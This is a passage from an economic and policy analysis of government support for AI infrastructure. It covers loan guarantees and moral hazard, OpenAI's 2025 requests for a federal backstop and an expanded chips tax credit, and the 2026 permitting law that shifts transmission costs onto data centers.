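The data center is the same in both columns, but with the guarantee the owners earn five times the return on their money and can lose only a third as much in the bad sale. They would reasonably accept riskier projects on those terms. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses. The government can limit it by guaranteeing only part of the loan or requiring the owners to put in more money.

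A policy of rescuing companies after they fail can have a similar effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *bailouts are good* describes economist Javier Bianchi's model, in which the best policy combines bailouts with a tax on companies' debt to keep them from borrowing too much in expectation of rescue.

Officials could also decide in advance when they would aid companies. Block favored writing general rules in calm times, because a crisis leaves little time to think. But she recognized that companies might take more risks if they knew the rules for getting help. The Commerce Department had raised the same objection to a proposal for such rules, warning that they would make aid seem inevitable. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer instead urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse aid. A promise to refuse would discourage risky borrowing only if lenders believed the government would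 keep it in a crisis.

### Whether public money would build anything new

When applied to public money, the shortfall premise is that private investors will build too little because they cannot borrow on reasonable terms. A high interest rate does not prove this, since it may reflect the loan's risk. In the $10 billion example, 9 percent may be a fair price for a loan that has an 18 percent chance of default and is secured by chips that age quickly. There would be evidence of a shortfall if lenders refused projects that are safer than they think, or projects that would greatly benefit the country in ways investors cannot profit from.

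The amount of private spending makes a general shortage of money unlikely. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend $10 billion about every five days, and Microsoft cut its forecast because suppliers were late. If a smaller builder cannot afford a site with a good power supply, a richer company will probably want the site.

The remedy premise depends on additionality, which is how much of the building happens only because of public support. Suppose a guarantee on the $10 billion loan in the example costs taxpayers $2 billion at fair value, about what a private guarantor would charge. If none of the project would go ahead without the guarantee, each dollar of new building costs taxpayers 20 cents. If nine tenths of it would have gone ahead anyway, only $1 billion of the building is new, and each dollar of it costs taxpayers $2.

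Even a project that needed a guarantee might add nothing to the country's total data center capacity. If chips and turbines are sold out, a guaranteed borrower can get them only by taking another company's place in the queue. One data center gets built instead of another, and the suppliers can charge more.

Congress included a test for additionality in the 1971 act that rescued Lockheed. A board had to find that the company could not get credit elsewhere on reasonable terms, and that its failure would seriously harm the economy or employment of the country or a region. The lender had to certify that it would not make the loan without the guarantee. The largest AI companies would fail the credit requirement today, though a newer builder might meet it.

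The best case for public credit is further up the supply chain, with the companies that make power equipment. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, now take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five. Before the pandemic, they took one year. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Like Anthropic, Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a plausible case for supporting these manufacturers with public loans, tax incentives or purchase commitments. They want governments to check first that a lack of money is holding the manufacturers back, since the obstacle may be a shortage of materials or skilled workers.

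They still oppose subsidies for data centers themselves. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a 100 MW data center more than half a billion dollars. An American data center would gain about as much by opening a year sooner, and governments can often speed up approvals without giving up tax revenue.

### If the race is existential

The strongest argument for a backstop starts from the stakes of the race with China. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that if winning that race is existential, public money, backstops and bailouts seem like the "natural endpoint". AI infrastructure needs a lot of capital, takes years to build and has uncertain returns. Nobody knows how long a chip bought today will be worth running. Private investors might sensibly avoid a project with these risks, even if it would make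 the country much safer.

Hashim argues that if officials really believe AI will decide national survival, they should accept a high price for more of it, including some failed projects. After all, governments do not leave the supply of warships to investors' appetite for risk. The argument challenges people who hold that belief but reject the spending it implies.

But the argument favors more computing power, which is different from keeping any one company in business. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major developers of leading models and that others would replace any that failed. Albergotti adds that when a technology company fails, its talented employees move to other companies.

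The hardware would survive as well. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors, and a court stops them from seizing its property during that time. If the company cannot recover, another can buy the data center. The chips would still be in the United States, and the original investors would bear the loss. This outcome satisfies the stakes and control premises without public money.

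Bankruptcy works less well if the whole industry is in trouble. There may be no buyer with enough cash, half-finished sites could stand empty, and chips could lose most of their value before anyone used them. A temporary program open to every builder would then be easier to defend than help for one company. But a crash would also be evidence that the industry had built more than its customers wanted, which would weaken the case for finishing every site.

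A rescue has opponents on the right as well as the left. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) compares the AI boom's debts with those behind the bailouts of 2008 and 2009, and warns that Washington is returning to the idea that some companies are too big to fail.

Government guarantees are hard to justify for ordinary commercial data centers. Private lenders should be willing to finance those that are as profitable as their builders expect, and guaranteeing those that are much less profitable will be expensive. Public money makes most sense for a project that loses money for its owners but is worth more to the country than it costs. A secure site for military AI might be such a project, but a data center that mainly answers customers' questions is much less likely to be.

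### What the railroads owed in return

If the government does help, it can ask for something in return. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws lessons from the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 and its amendments, under which the government gave railroad companies alternating one-mile sections of land along their tracks and 30-year loans at low interest. The railroad made the land more valuable, so the companies profited twice from the same subsidy. They also sold private bonds secured by the same assets as the government's loans.

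The government attached conditions that gave it reduced rates for its own freight and passengers, but farmers in towns with only one railroad had no such protection. Shipping goods a short distance from one of these towns could cost twice as much per pound as shipping them farther on a route with competing railroads. After decades of complaints, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railroads from unfairly favoring some customers.

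Wheeler concludes that if public money pays for AI infrastructure, the owners should have to offer it to everyone on fair and equal terms. For data centers, this could mean renting some of the chips to universities, small companies and the owner's competitors at published prices. A chip running one customer's model cannot run another's at the same time, though Wheeler counts computing capacity among the things people can share without using them up. The rule would therefore burden the owner, because while chips are scarce, promising one customer access means turning another away.

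The comparison with railroads has other limits. Track lasts for decades, but operators replace AI chips every three to six years, so a 30-year loan for chips would last at least five times as long as its collateral. AI customers can also choose among several large cloud companies, while a farmer served by only one railroad had no such choice. Open access matters most where public support would help create a monopoly.

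Later rescues show how the government can bargain over financial terms. In 1979 Congress offered Chrysler up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees, but only if its banks, workers, suppliers, dealers and others contributed at least $1.43 billion in aid or concessions. The government also took warrants, which gave it the right to buy Chrysler shares at $13 each. Chrysler recovered and repaid its $1.2 billion in loans seven years early. The government then sold the warrants at a $311 million profit. Block notes that the government had still gambled with taxpayers' money on terms that private lenders refused.

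For an AI data center, similar terms could include a large investment by the owners, first claim on the site if the company fails, and warrants that let the government share in the gains if it does well. The loan should also be due before the chips lose most of their value. The government would have to settle these terms before lending, while the company still needs its help. With the railroads, 25 years passed between the first land grants and the creation of the commission that protected their customers.

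## OpenAI's requests for federal support in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for several kinds of federal financial support, then spent several days clarifying which kinds it did not want. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published its requests, its executives corrected themselves in public, and a senator questioned them in writing. OpenAI and its critics still disagree about what it asked for. Much of the confusion comes from treating tax credits, guarantees for suppliers and guarantees for data centers as a single request.

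### The letter of October 27

Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. To close the "electron gap" with China, he proposed a national target of 100 GW of new power capacity a year, nearly double what the United States added in 2024. The target was meant for the whole economy, since OpenAI's entire 10 GW Stargate program would need only a tenth of one year's additions.

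Lehane wanted the government to "step back" on regulation and "lean in" with money. His main proposals for public money were:

- a wider tax credit, covering AI data centers, AI server production, parts for the power grid and the suppliers of chip factories
- grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers
- federal loans and grants for long-distance power lines
- a reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials, modeled on the country's emergency oil reserve

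He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would jointly set up data centers for secret defense and intelligence work.

As evidence of a shortfall, Lehane wrote that critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive and that one Midwestern power line had taken 13 years to complete. He did not name a data center that lacked investors, and he reported that OpenAI's six announced Stargate sites would bring over $400 billion of investment in three years.

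### What the tax credit would be worth

The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, covers part of what a company spends on building and equipping a chip factory in the United States. Sources give different rates for the credit because Congress first set it at 25 percent, then in July 2025 raised it to 35 percent for property that comes into use after the end of that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the 35 percent rate, which is the relevant one for the data centers in Lehane's letter.

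At 35 percent, the owner of a $10 billion data center could get back up to $3.5 billion, compared with the $2 billion the borrower saved in the earlier example of a guaranteed $10 billion loan.

Much of the money would go to companies that can easily raise it themselves. If half of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 qualified, the credit would cost the government at least $126 billion for that year. Those companies already plan to build on that scale without the credit, so little of that money would pay for additional data centers.

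The cost would depend mostly on whether chips are eligible, which Lehane's wording leaves unclear. "AI server production" could mean only the factories that assemble servers, while "AI data centers" could include everything inside the building, including the chips.

Lehane suggested that the White House work with Congress on expanding the Chips Act tax credit. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks US to expand Chips Act tax credit*, the Treasury has some discretion in interpreting the credit, but Congress defined its scope, so expanding it would probably require a new law.

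### Friar's "backstop"

On November 5, nine days after Lehane's letter, Sarah Friar said at a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support to pay for chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the "loan to value", the share of an asset's value that a company can borrow. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly."

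Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that Friar then praised the government for understanding that AI is "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China. When Krouse asked whether OpenAI was discussing such a guarantee with the White House, Friar said officials regularly sought the company's views, but that there was "nothing to announce".

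That night she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She wrote that she had meant American strength in technology would come from industrial capacity, which required both business and government to play their part. Tom's Hardware found this hard to reconcile with the original exchange, in which industrial capacity seemed a minor theme.

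Friar's word "backstop" accurately described what a loan guarantee does, but her reported answer left out a condition in OpenAI's earlier proposal. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny*, published in September, supported guarantees for AI companies that buy American-made chips and listed cheaper financing for those companies among the benefits. Because most advanced chips come from East Asia, requiring American-made chips makes the guarantee partly a way to find customers for American factories, rather than mainly a way to help data center builders borrow.

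### The White House and Altman respond

On November 6 David Sacks ruled out a "federal bailout for AI" in a post that Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025) presents as a response to Friar. According to WMBD Radio, Sacks also said that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier, so that companies could build quickly without raising household electricity rates. The next day, unnamed officials said that a financial backstop was not under consideration, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported. Neither statement ruled out a wider tax credit, which would be a subsidy for healthy companies rather than a rescue.

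Altman also responded on November 6, in a post that CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. If OpenAI failed, he said, other companies would continue serving customers. He expected OpenAI to reach annualized revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of the year and put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He thought it was riskier for OpenAI to have too little computing power than too much.

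Altman made an exception for chip factories. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for them with the government but had not formally applied for financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). The CHIPS Act already provided for such loans and guarantees, so support for more factories would not have required a new program. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had distributed only $5.5 billion of the authorized $75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges Trump Administration to Expand Chips Act Incentives for AI Infrastructure* (2025).

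On November 7 Altman defended the tax credit as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" in a post quoted by The Star's *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025). He argued that rebuilding American industry would help everyone, including OpenAI. He was right that the risk is different, but a 35 percent credit could easily cost taxpayers more than a guarantee.

### Computing power owned by the government

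Altman suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure themselves. In a passage that SpaceDaily quotes, he wrote that the "upside" should then go to the government as well. He imagined national reserves of computing power and said governments might provide cheaper capital to build them.

Taxpayers would bear the losses but would also own the chips and decide how to use them. Ownership fits the stakes premise better than a guarantee does, since it would give the government some of the computing power that the premise says decides national strength. The comparison with an oil reserve is weak, though, because oil keeps for decades and unused computing time can't be stored. AI chips also age quickly, so the government would need work for the machines from the first day.

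Altman also wrote that governments might "offtake a lot of computing power", meaning agree in advance to buy it. If the seller were OpenAI or one of its landlords, a private company would own the data center and have the federal government as a customer. A lender could treat a long federal contract almost like a guarantee. Lehane's March submission had listed "government offtake and guarantees" together, as a way to give the government computing power and show markets that there would be demand. Altman's proposal therefore differs from a backstop only if the government owns the site, or buys computing power it needs for no more than it would pay another seller.

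He also accepted a role for the state as insurer of last resort against a catastrophe such as a nationwide cyberattack that uses AI. If that insurance limited what AI companies owed the victims, it would resemble the protection Congress gave nuclear power companies in 1957.

### Which companies the guarantees would cover

In the October letter, Lehane discusses the tax credit and guarantees in separate paragraphs. He names AI data centers in the paragraph on the tax credit but not in the one on guarantees, where he asks for grants, loans or guarantees to give "manufacturers" the certainty and capital to expand. The products he lists there are copper, aluminum, electrical steel, rare earths, chip inputs and grid equipment such as transformers, switchgear and cables. He suggests starting with the Energy Department's loan office and with existing powers under Title III of the Defense Production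 Act, which lets the government fund the production of materials for national defense.

Lehane's request for guarantees is much better read as covering only suppliers, not data center operators, because an operator is not normally a manufacturer and all of his examples are suppliers. The letter does offer some support for a broader reading. Lehane opens that part of it by saying that AI has exposed weaknesses in the US "industrial base", with examples ranging from minerals to "data center construction", and then asks for guarantees to expand "industrial base capacity". An official who wanted to lend to a data center could cite that passage.

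Some news coverage blurred the distinction. PYMNTS said the support was for "AI manufacturers", a phrase Lehane did not use. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* followed the text more closely, connecting the guarantees to industries where China distorts the market.

On November 18 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She correctly said that OpenAI wanted the tax credit to cover its data centers. She also said that OpenAI had asked for Defense Production Act guarantees or grants that "could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". The October letter she cited for this does not support such a direct link, because cheaper transformers would help hospitals and steel mills as well as OpenAI's data centers.

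Altman described OpenAI's letter as a set of ideas for supporting "domestic supply chain/manufacturing", according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*. That description fits the guarantees but leaves out the tax credit for data centers, which would probably have been worth far more to OpenAI and its partners.

Altman's statement that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers fits the October letter better than it fits the company's earlier requests. In March, Lehane supported guarantees, loans and tax credits as ways to get enough capital into "building AI infrastructure in the US", right after remarking how much capital data centers need. OpenAI may have changed its position between March and November, but Altman did not say so.

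Anthropic had already proposed much the same supplier guarantees in July. Microsoft's *Winning the AI race*, testimony to Congress from earlier in 2025, asked for federal support to expand and modernize the grid. All three companies need equipment that they do not make, and public money for the manufacturers would benefit these companies without appearing in their own accounts.

### Warren's second letter

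Warren (2026) made a more careful case in a January letter to Altman. She now described the guarantees as support for manufacturing, including grid components, and pointed out that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not for the AI industry as a whole. The Decoder (2025) had made a similar point in November, arguing that guarantees for the whole sector would move risk to the public and might benefit OpenAI most.

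This objection is serious because other companies own much of the infrastructure OpenAI uses. Warren cited a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. A federal guarantee for Oracle or the cloud company CoreWeave could lower OpenAI's rent and make lenders more willing to finance its next site, even though such a guarantee would not strictly be for an OpenAI data center.

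Warren also estimated that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. She counted $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the following five years. She left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027 combined, which would reduce the gap to $210 billion. But her estimate also assumes that OpenAI can spend all its revenue on computing power, when it must also pay staff and other costs. The estimate is too rough to show that OpenAI will run out of money, but it shows how much the company depends on fast growth or new investors.

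Sacks had not answered the November letter when Warren wrote to Altman ten weeks later. She asked whether OpenAI stood by everything in the October letter, whether the tax credit would cover chip purchases, and whether the company would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She wanted answers by February 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### What each request said about China

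| Text | Help for data centers | Help for suppliers | China's place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| March submission | Guarantees, purchase commitments, loans and tax credits | Priority in the queue for turbines and grid equipment | Investment will go to Chinese-backed projects if America is slow (displacement) |
| September blueprint | Guarantees for buying American-made chips | More certain demand for chip factories, and priority orders for power equipment | China builds power plants faster (shortfall) |
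| October letter | Tax credit | Tax credit, grants, loans and guarantees | China adds more power capacity and distorts metals markets (shortfall) |
| Friar, November 5 | A guarantee for chip financing, withdrawn that night | A general call for industrial capacity | AI is a strategic asset in competition with China (stakes) |
| Altman, November 6–7 | No guarantees for OpenAI, but possible government-owned sites | Tax credit, and guarantees for chip factories | He relied mainly on market discipline |

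In his October letter, Lehane claimed that Chinese policy distorts the markets for copper, aluminum, electrical steel and rare earths. This claim is narrower than his March warning that money would flow to Chinese projects, which the letter does not repeat. It is also the best argument for public credit in any of these texts, though it does not depend on AI. A bank might refuse to lend to a sound American refinery because state-backed Chinese competitors could push prices below the refinery's costs. The refinery's owners can do little about that risk, and officials can test the claim by looking at prices and refused loans.

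The argument that Chinese state support is driving American companies out of business does not extend to data centers, because it is not happening to their American operators. Friar's argument about data centers relied only on the premise that AI is a strategic asset. That premise can explain why a government would want more computing power, but it is not evidence that lenders are refusing to finance it.

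Warren accepted part of the argument about what was at stake, calling continued leadership in AI critical for the economy and national security. She also described tax credits and loan guarantees as important tools, but she disagreed with OpenAI about what the government should do and who would keep the profits if taxpayers took the risk.

### What OpenAI has proposed since

By July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, wrote that Altman was floating the same share for all the leading AI companies. Altman had argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI. A week later he said that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies",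 but he did not specify them in the remarks quoted by Smillie (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*.

A government stake would partly answer Warren's question about sharing the gains. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had objected to government ownership in June. He said America would not win the race if it beat China but ended up with "a CCP-style social credit system", Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks was using China to argue that Washington should stay out, although OpenAI had cited it in 2025 as a reason for Washington to do more.

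On November 5, 2026, exactly a year after Friar's remarks, OpenAI promised to cover the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It also proposed rules to protect residents near any company's data centers. Such rules would reassure communities and keep competitors from undercutting OpenAI by refusing to pay the same costs. The pledge applies only to future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, so it would not cover a site like Abilene, where other companies own the buildings and rent out the computing power.

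## Permits, state laws and power bills: the case for regulatory relief

AI companies and their supporters also cite the rivalry with China when they ask for looser rules, which cost the Treasury little or nothing. The argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Faster grid connections add computing capacity, because a finished data center can sit without electricity while it waits to be connected. State laws on AI models, and lawsuits over the harm those models do, have much less to do with how many data centers get built.

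The biggest change in the rules came on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It speeds up federal permits, makes them harder to challenge and charges data centers for the power lines they need. Supporters say it protects electricity customers, while some critics call it a bailout for AI.

### What the permitting law changes

Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, introduced the bill on September 30. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that fifteen Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against it. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Aidan Mackenzie called the bill the most ambitious attempt to speed up infrastructure permitting in modern American history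 in the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). The bill is nearly 500 pages long and also covers power plants, pipelines, mines and housing.

One of the laws it amends is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. NEPA applies only if a project needs federal approval, money or land. Most data centers stand on private land, and the building itself often needs no federal approval, although filling in wetlands requires a permit under the Clean Water Act. Pipelines, nuclear plants and long power lines need federal approval much more often. The Act therefore helps data centers mainly by speeding up the projects that supply their power.

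As introduced, the bill gave agencies one year to decide on permits for more than 40 types of energy projects and let developers sue over delays, according to Skeete's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a summary for students.

Opponents of a project get less time to sue. They have generally had up to six years to claim that an agency broke the law, and the bill as introduced cut this to 150 days. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that the signed law also limits who can sue. Many cases will go straight to appeals courts, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubted that this would always produce faster rulings.

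Opponents may also gain less from winning in court. Judges have often halted a project until the agency corrected its mistake. The Act limits their power to do so even after they find a violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). Under the bill as introduced, most projects could go ahead while the agency corrected its review, so a developer might fill in a wetland before the agency had properly studied it.

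Before Congress acted, the Supreme Court had already told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies in *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a Utah railway. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), from the advocacy group ClearPath Action, presents the bill's limits on courts as consistent with that decision. Some of the speed that people credit to the Act may therefore come from the ruling.

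The Act also makes permits harder to revoke. Energy developers of all kinds have reason to want this. President Biden canceled a permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on an offshore wind farm that was mostly built. A permit that survives a change of president reduces lenders' risk, which lowers borrowing costs without a government guarantee. But officials have less freedom to act if they later find that a project is doing more harm than they expected.

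A dispute over a Nevada data center shows how environmental law can stop construction directly. Federal officials approved the project, the first data center on federal land, based on a review they had completed for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval because environmental groups were likely to prove that relying on the solar review violated NEPA. The officials' attempt to save time partly caused the delay. Limiting what courts may do would not necessarily have prevented it, because the board is part of the department and not a court.

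### Power lines and the timetable of the race

The Act's strongest link to AI is its rules on transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. A state can block a line that would mostly serve its neighbors. Federal regulators have been able to approve some lines over a state's objection, but only inside special corridors. Orrick reports that the Act extends this power beyond those corridors. *The Senate's Permitting Bill Is a Handout to Data Centers* (Grimes and Lemon, 2026) says the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can step in if a state rejects a line or takes more than a year to decide. FERC can also start considering an application while the state is still reviewing it.

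Grid operators must plan new lines and new power plant connections together at least every two years. At present, a developer can wait years in the queue to connect a plant and then learn that it has to pay for a major upgrade. Planning for several plants at once should make these surprises less common.

These changes address a real problem, the long waits for power lines and grid connections that Anthropic described in 2025. Better rules for power lines deal with those waits more directly than public credit does.

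But the benefits will come slowly. Even if the Act halved the usual wait of ten years or more, a developer who applied for a new line in 2027 would not have it until at least 2032. The Act will do little for the data centers that Anthropic wanted open by 2028, except where a permit or lawsuit is holding up a project that is otherwise ready. It could matter more in the early 2030s, but by then China may be able to make many more chips. The shortage of transformers and turbines will also remain, because faster permitting does not speed up their manufacture.

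### Who pays for the power lines

A utility that builds a power line for a data center usually recovers the cost through customers' bills. If the charges are spread over everyone in the region, households pay for part of a line they did not need. If the data center closes or never opens, they may pay for the rest.

In March 2026 several companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover such costs themselves. The pledge was voluntary and, according to TechRadar, gave little detail on what the companies would pay for. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by a vote of 417 to 3, as Hale (2026) reported in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*.

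The House bill covered more costs than the pledge had spelled out, but it only told state regulators to "consider" making data centers of 100 MW or more pay for the power plants, transmission lines and local wires built to serve them. BTW Media reported that utilities could also demand a financial guarantee from the data center under that standard. The House committee had narrowed an earlier version that could have applied to other large electricity users. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* predicted that the change would annoy technology companies. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said the bill left "significant gaps" in consumer protection.

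Heinrich blocked the House bill in the Senate, saying it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Latitude Media noted that his own proposal, the GRID Savings Act, covered only transmission, while the House bill also covered power plants and local wires. But his bill relied on FERC, whose rules are binding, while the House bill left the decision to each state.

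The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act follows Heinrich's approach:

| Measure | Costs it covers | Who has to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | Power and grid costs, without much detail | The companies, voluntarily | Several large companies signed |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, September 2026 | New power plants, transmission and local wires | State regulators, who could decide against it | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
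| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, December 2026 | Transmission | FERC, through binding rules | Signed into law |

The new law applies to AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines and gives FERC 90 days from the signing to propose rules for sharing the costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The deadline falls in early March 2027. The final rules will come later, and companies can challenge them in court.

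Heinrich's office estimates that data centers will pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the earlier rules. Edwards reports that the figures come from Grid Strategies, a consulting firm. If households would otherwise have paid all of the extra $3.5 billion a year, each of the country's roughly 130 million households would save an average of about $27 a year. Businesses would have paid a share, so the average household saving should be smaller.

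Data centers can afford the charge. The full $5.5 billion a year is less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. If the $55 billion were split in proportion to capacity among data centers totaling 50 GW, Anthropic's estimate of what American AI will need by 2028, a 100 MW site would pay about $110 million over the decade. The owner would gain more than that if the Act let the site open just two months sooner, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' findings on the cost of delay.

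That helps explain why the industry could accept the charges. Before the bill appeared, a coalition that favors data centers had written to Congress asking for faster permits for power lines, with the costs going to the customers who benefit. Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, cites this letter as evidence that the Act gives the industry everything it wanted. But consumer advocates also want the customers who benefit to pay, though the two sides can still disagree about who those customers are.

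### Where customers could still pay

Who pays for a new power line often depends on forecasts. Grimes and Lemon point out that planners divide the cost among the customers they expect to benefit, using demand estimates that come partly from technology companies. The Act requires data centers to pay for their own connections and to pay a fee if they leave early, but Grimes and Lemon warn that these rules do not cover every cost.

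Suppose a region builds a $1 billion power line and planners assign 80 percent of the cost to future data centers. If half of those data centers never open, $400 million of the expected payments will be missing. Cancellation fees might recover some of it, but other customers would have to pay the rest. The danger is realistic because so many requests for power are speculative. A large deposit, due before construction begins, would discourage such requests and protect other customers.

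The Act does less about the price of electricity itself. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected that share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. When demand grows faster than supply, the market price can rise for everyone, including people who live far from any data center, even if the company that owns the data center pays in full for its own electricity and power line. More power plants would help, which is why Heinrich and his co-sponsors say that faster permits will lower bills, but plants take years to build and demand is already growing.

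Some developers will avoid the grid and some of the new transmission charges by generating electricity on site, mostly from gas. According to *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* (Chow, 2026), environmentalists argue that the bill will make gas-powered data centers easier to build. Charging for new power lines could lead more developers to generate their own power, though the charge is small compared with the value of opening early.

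### Protection for customers or a covert bailout

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the Act is an AI bailout because it is "loaded up with giveaways to the AI sector" (a phrase from the text above their article). Heinrich says it will "make data centers pay their fair share". These claims concern different parts of the Act, so both could be partly right.

The Act's provisions do not fit Block's definition of a bailout, even a covert one, because companies can benefit without being in financial trouble. The same rules help wind farms, mines and housing, and the law raises some costs for data centers.

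The word "giveaway" fits better. Environmental groups, Native American tribes and people who live near a project lose some of their power to delay or stop it, and the developer gains. The government pays the developer nothing, but a project with a secure permit is worth more than one a judge might halt. If an agency has overlooked pollution or damage to a river, the people nearby bear the harm while the agency corrects its study. The benefit to data centers is hard to estimate because it depends on how many of their power projects would have run into legal trouble.

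Heinrich said the bill would strengthen consultation with tribes, but Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada, voted against it because she believed its changes to historic preservation law threatened tribal sovereignty. Mackenzie's outline of the bill for the Institute for Progress helps explain the disagreement. The bill would write the duty to consult into law, but it would also give agencies more authority over the final decision and limit court review, leaving tribes less able to challenge the result.

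The claim that the Act protects customers is true for transmission if FERC writes strong rules. The claim that customers will not pay more because of data centers is exaggerated, since the Act leaves them exposed to higher market prices and mistaken forecasts. Senator Tim Kaine and people in Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry, were still worried about utility costs after the signing, according to television reporter Tom Fitzgerald's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (2026). Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) called the provisions "neither all good nor all bad".

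### China at the signing, prices in Congress

The bill's four sponsors made their case without mentioning China in the statements they issued with a revised version on November 7. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources published the statements as *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*. Heinrich spoke of energy costs, jobs and data centers' bills, and Whitehouse spoke of clean energy and union jobs. Capito said she wanted to make life more affordable, and Lee said he wanted to make it easier to build in America.

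Before the Senate vote, Trump promoted the bill as a victory for American energy "independence and dominance" that would lower families' costs, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). At the signing, he said China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had opened one. The White House instead emphasized faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs in the heading of *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

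Trump's comparison is evidence that the United States builds power plants slowly, but it does not show that China gains computing power when an American project is late, because China's main shortage is of chips. Permits are also not the only reason for the difference. Vogtle in Georgia, the most recent American nuclear plant to add reactors, received its federal license in 2012 but did not open the new units until 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

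The industry coalition made the connection with AI more explicit. In the passage Johnson quotes, it wrote that faster permits would let American companies build the data centers needed to "lead in artificial intelligence", but it listed cheaper projects, lower electricity prices and more competitive factories first. Politicians and lobbyists choose arguments they expect to persuade people, so we can't tell from these texts why anyone voted for the bill. We can tell that its supporters had a complete argument for it that did not depend on China.

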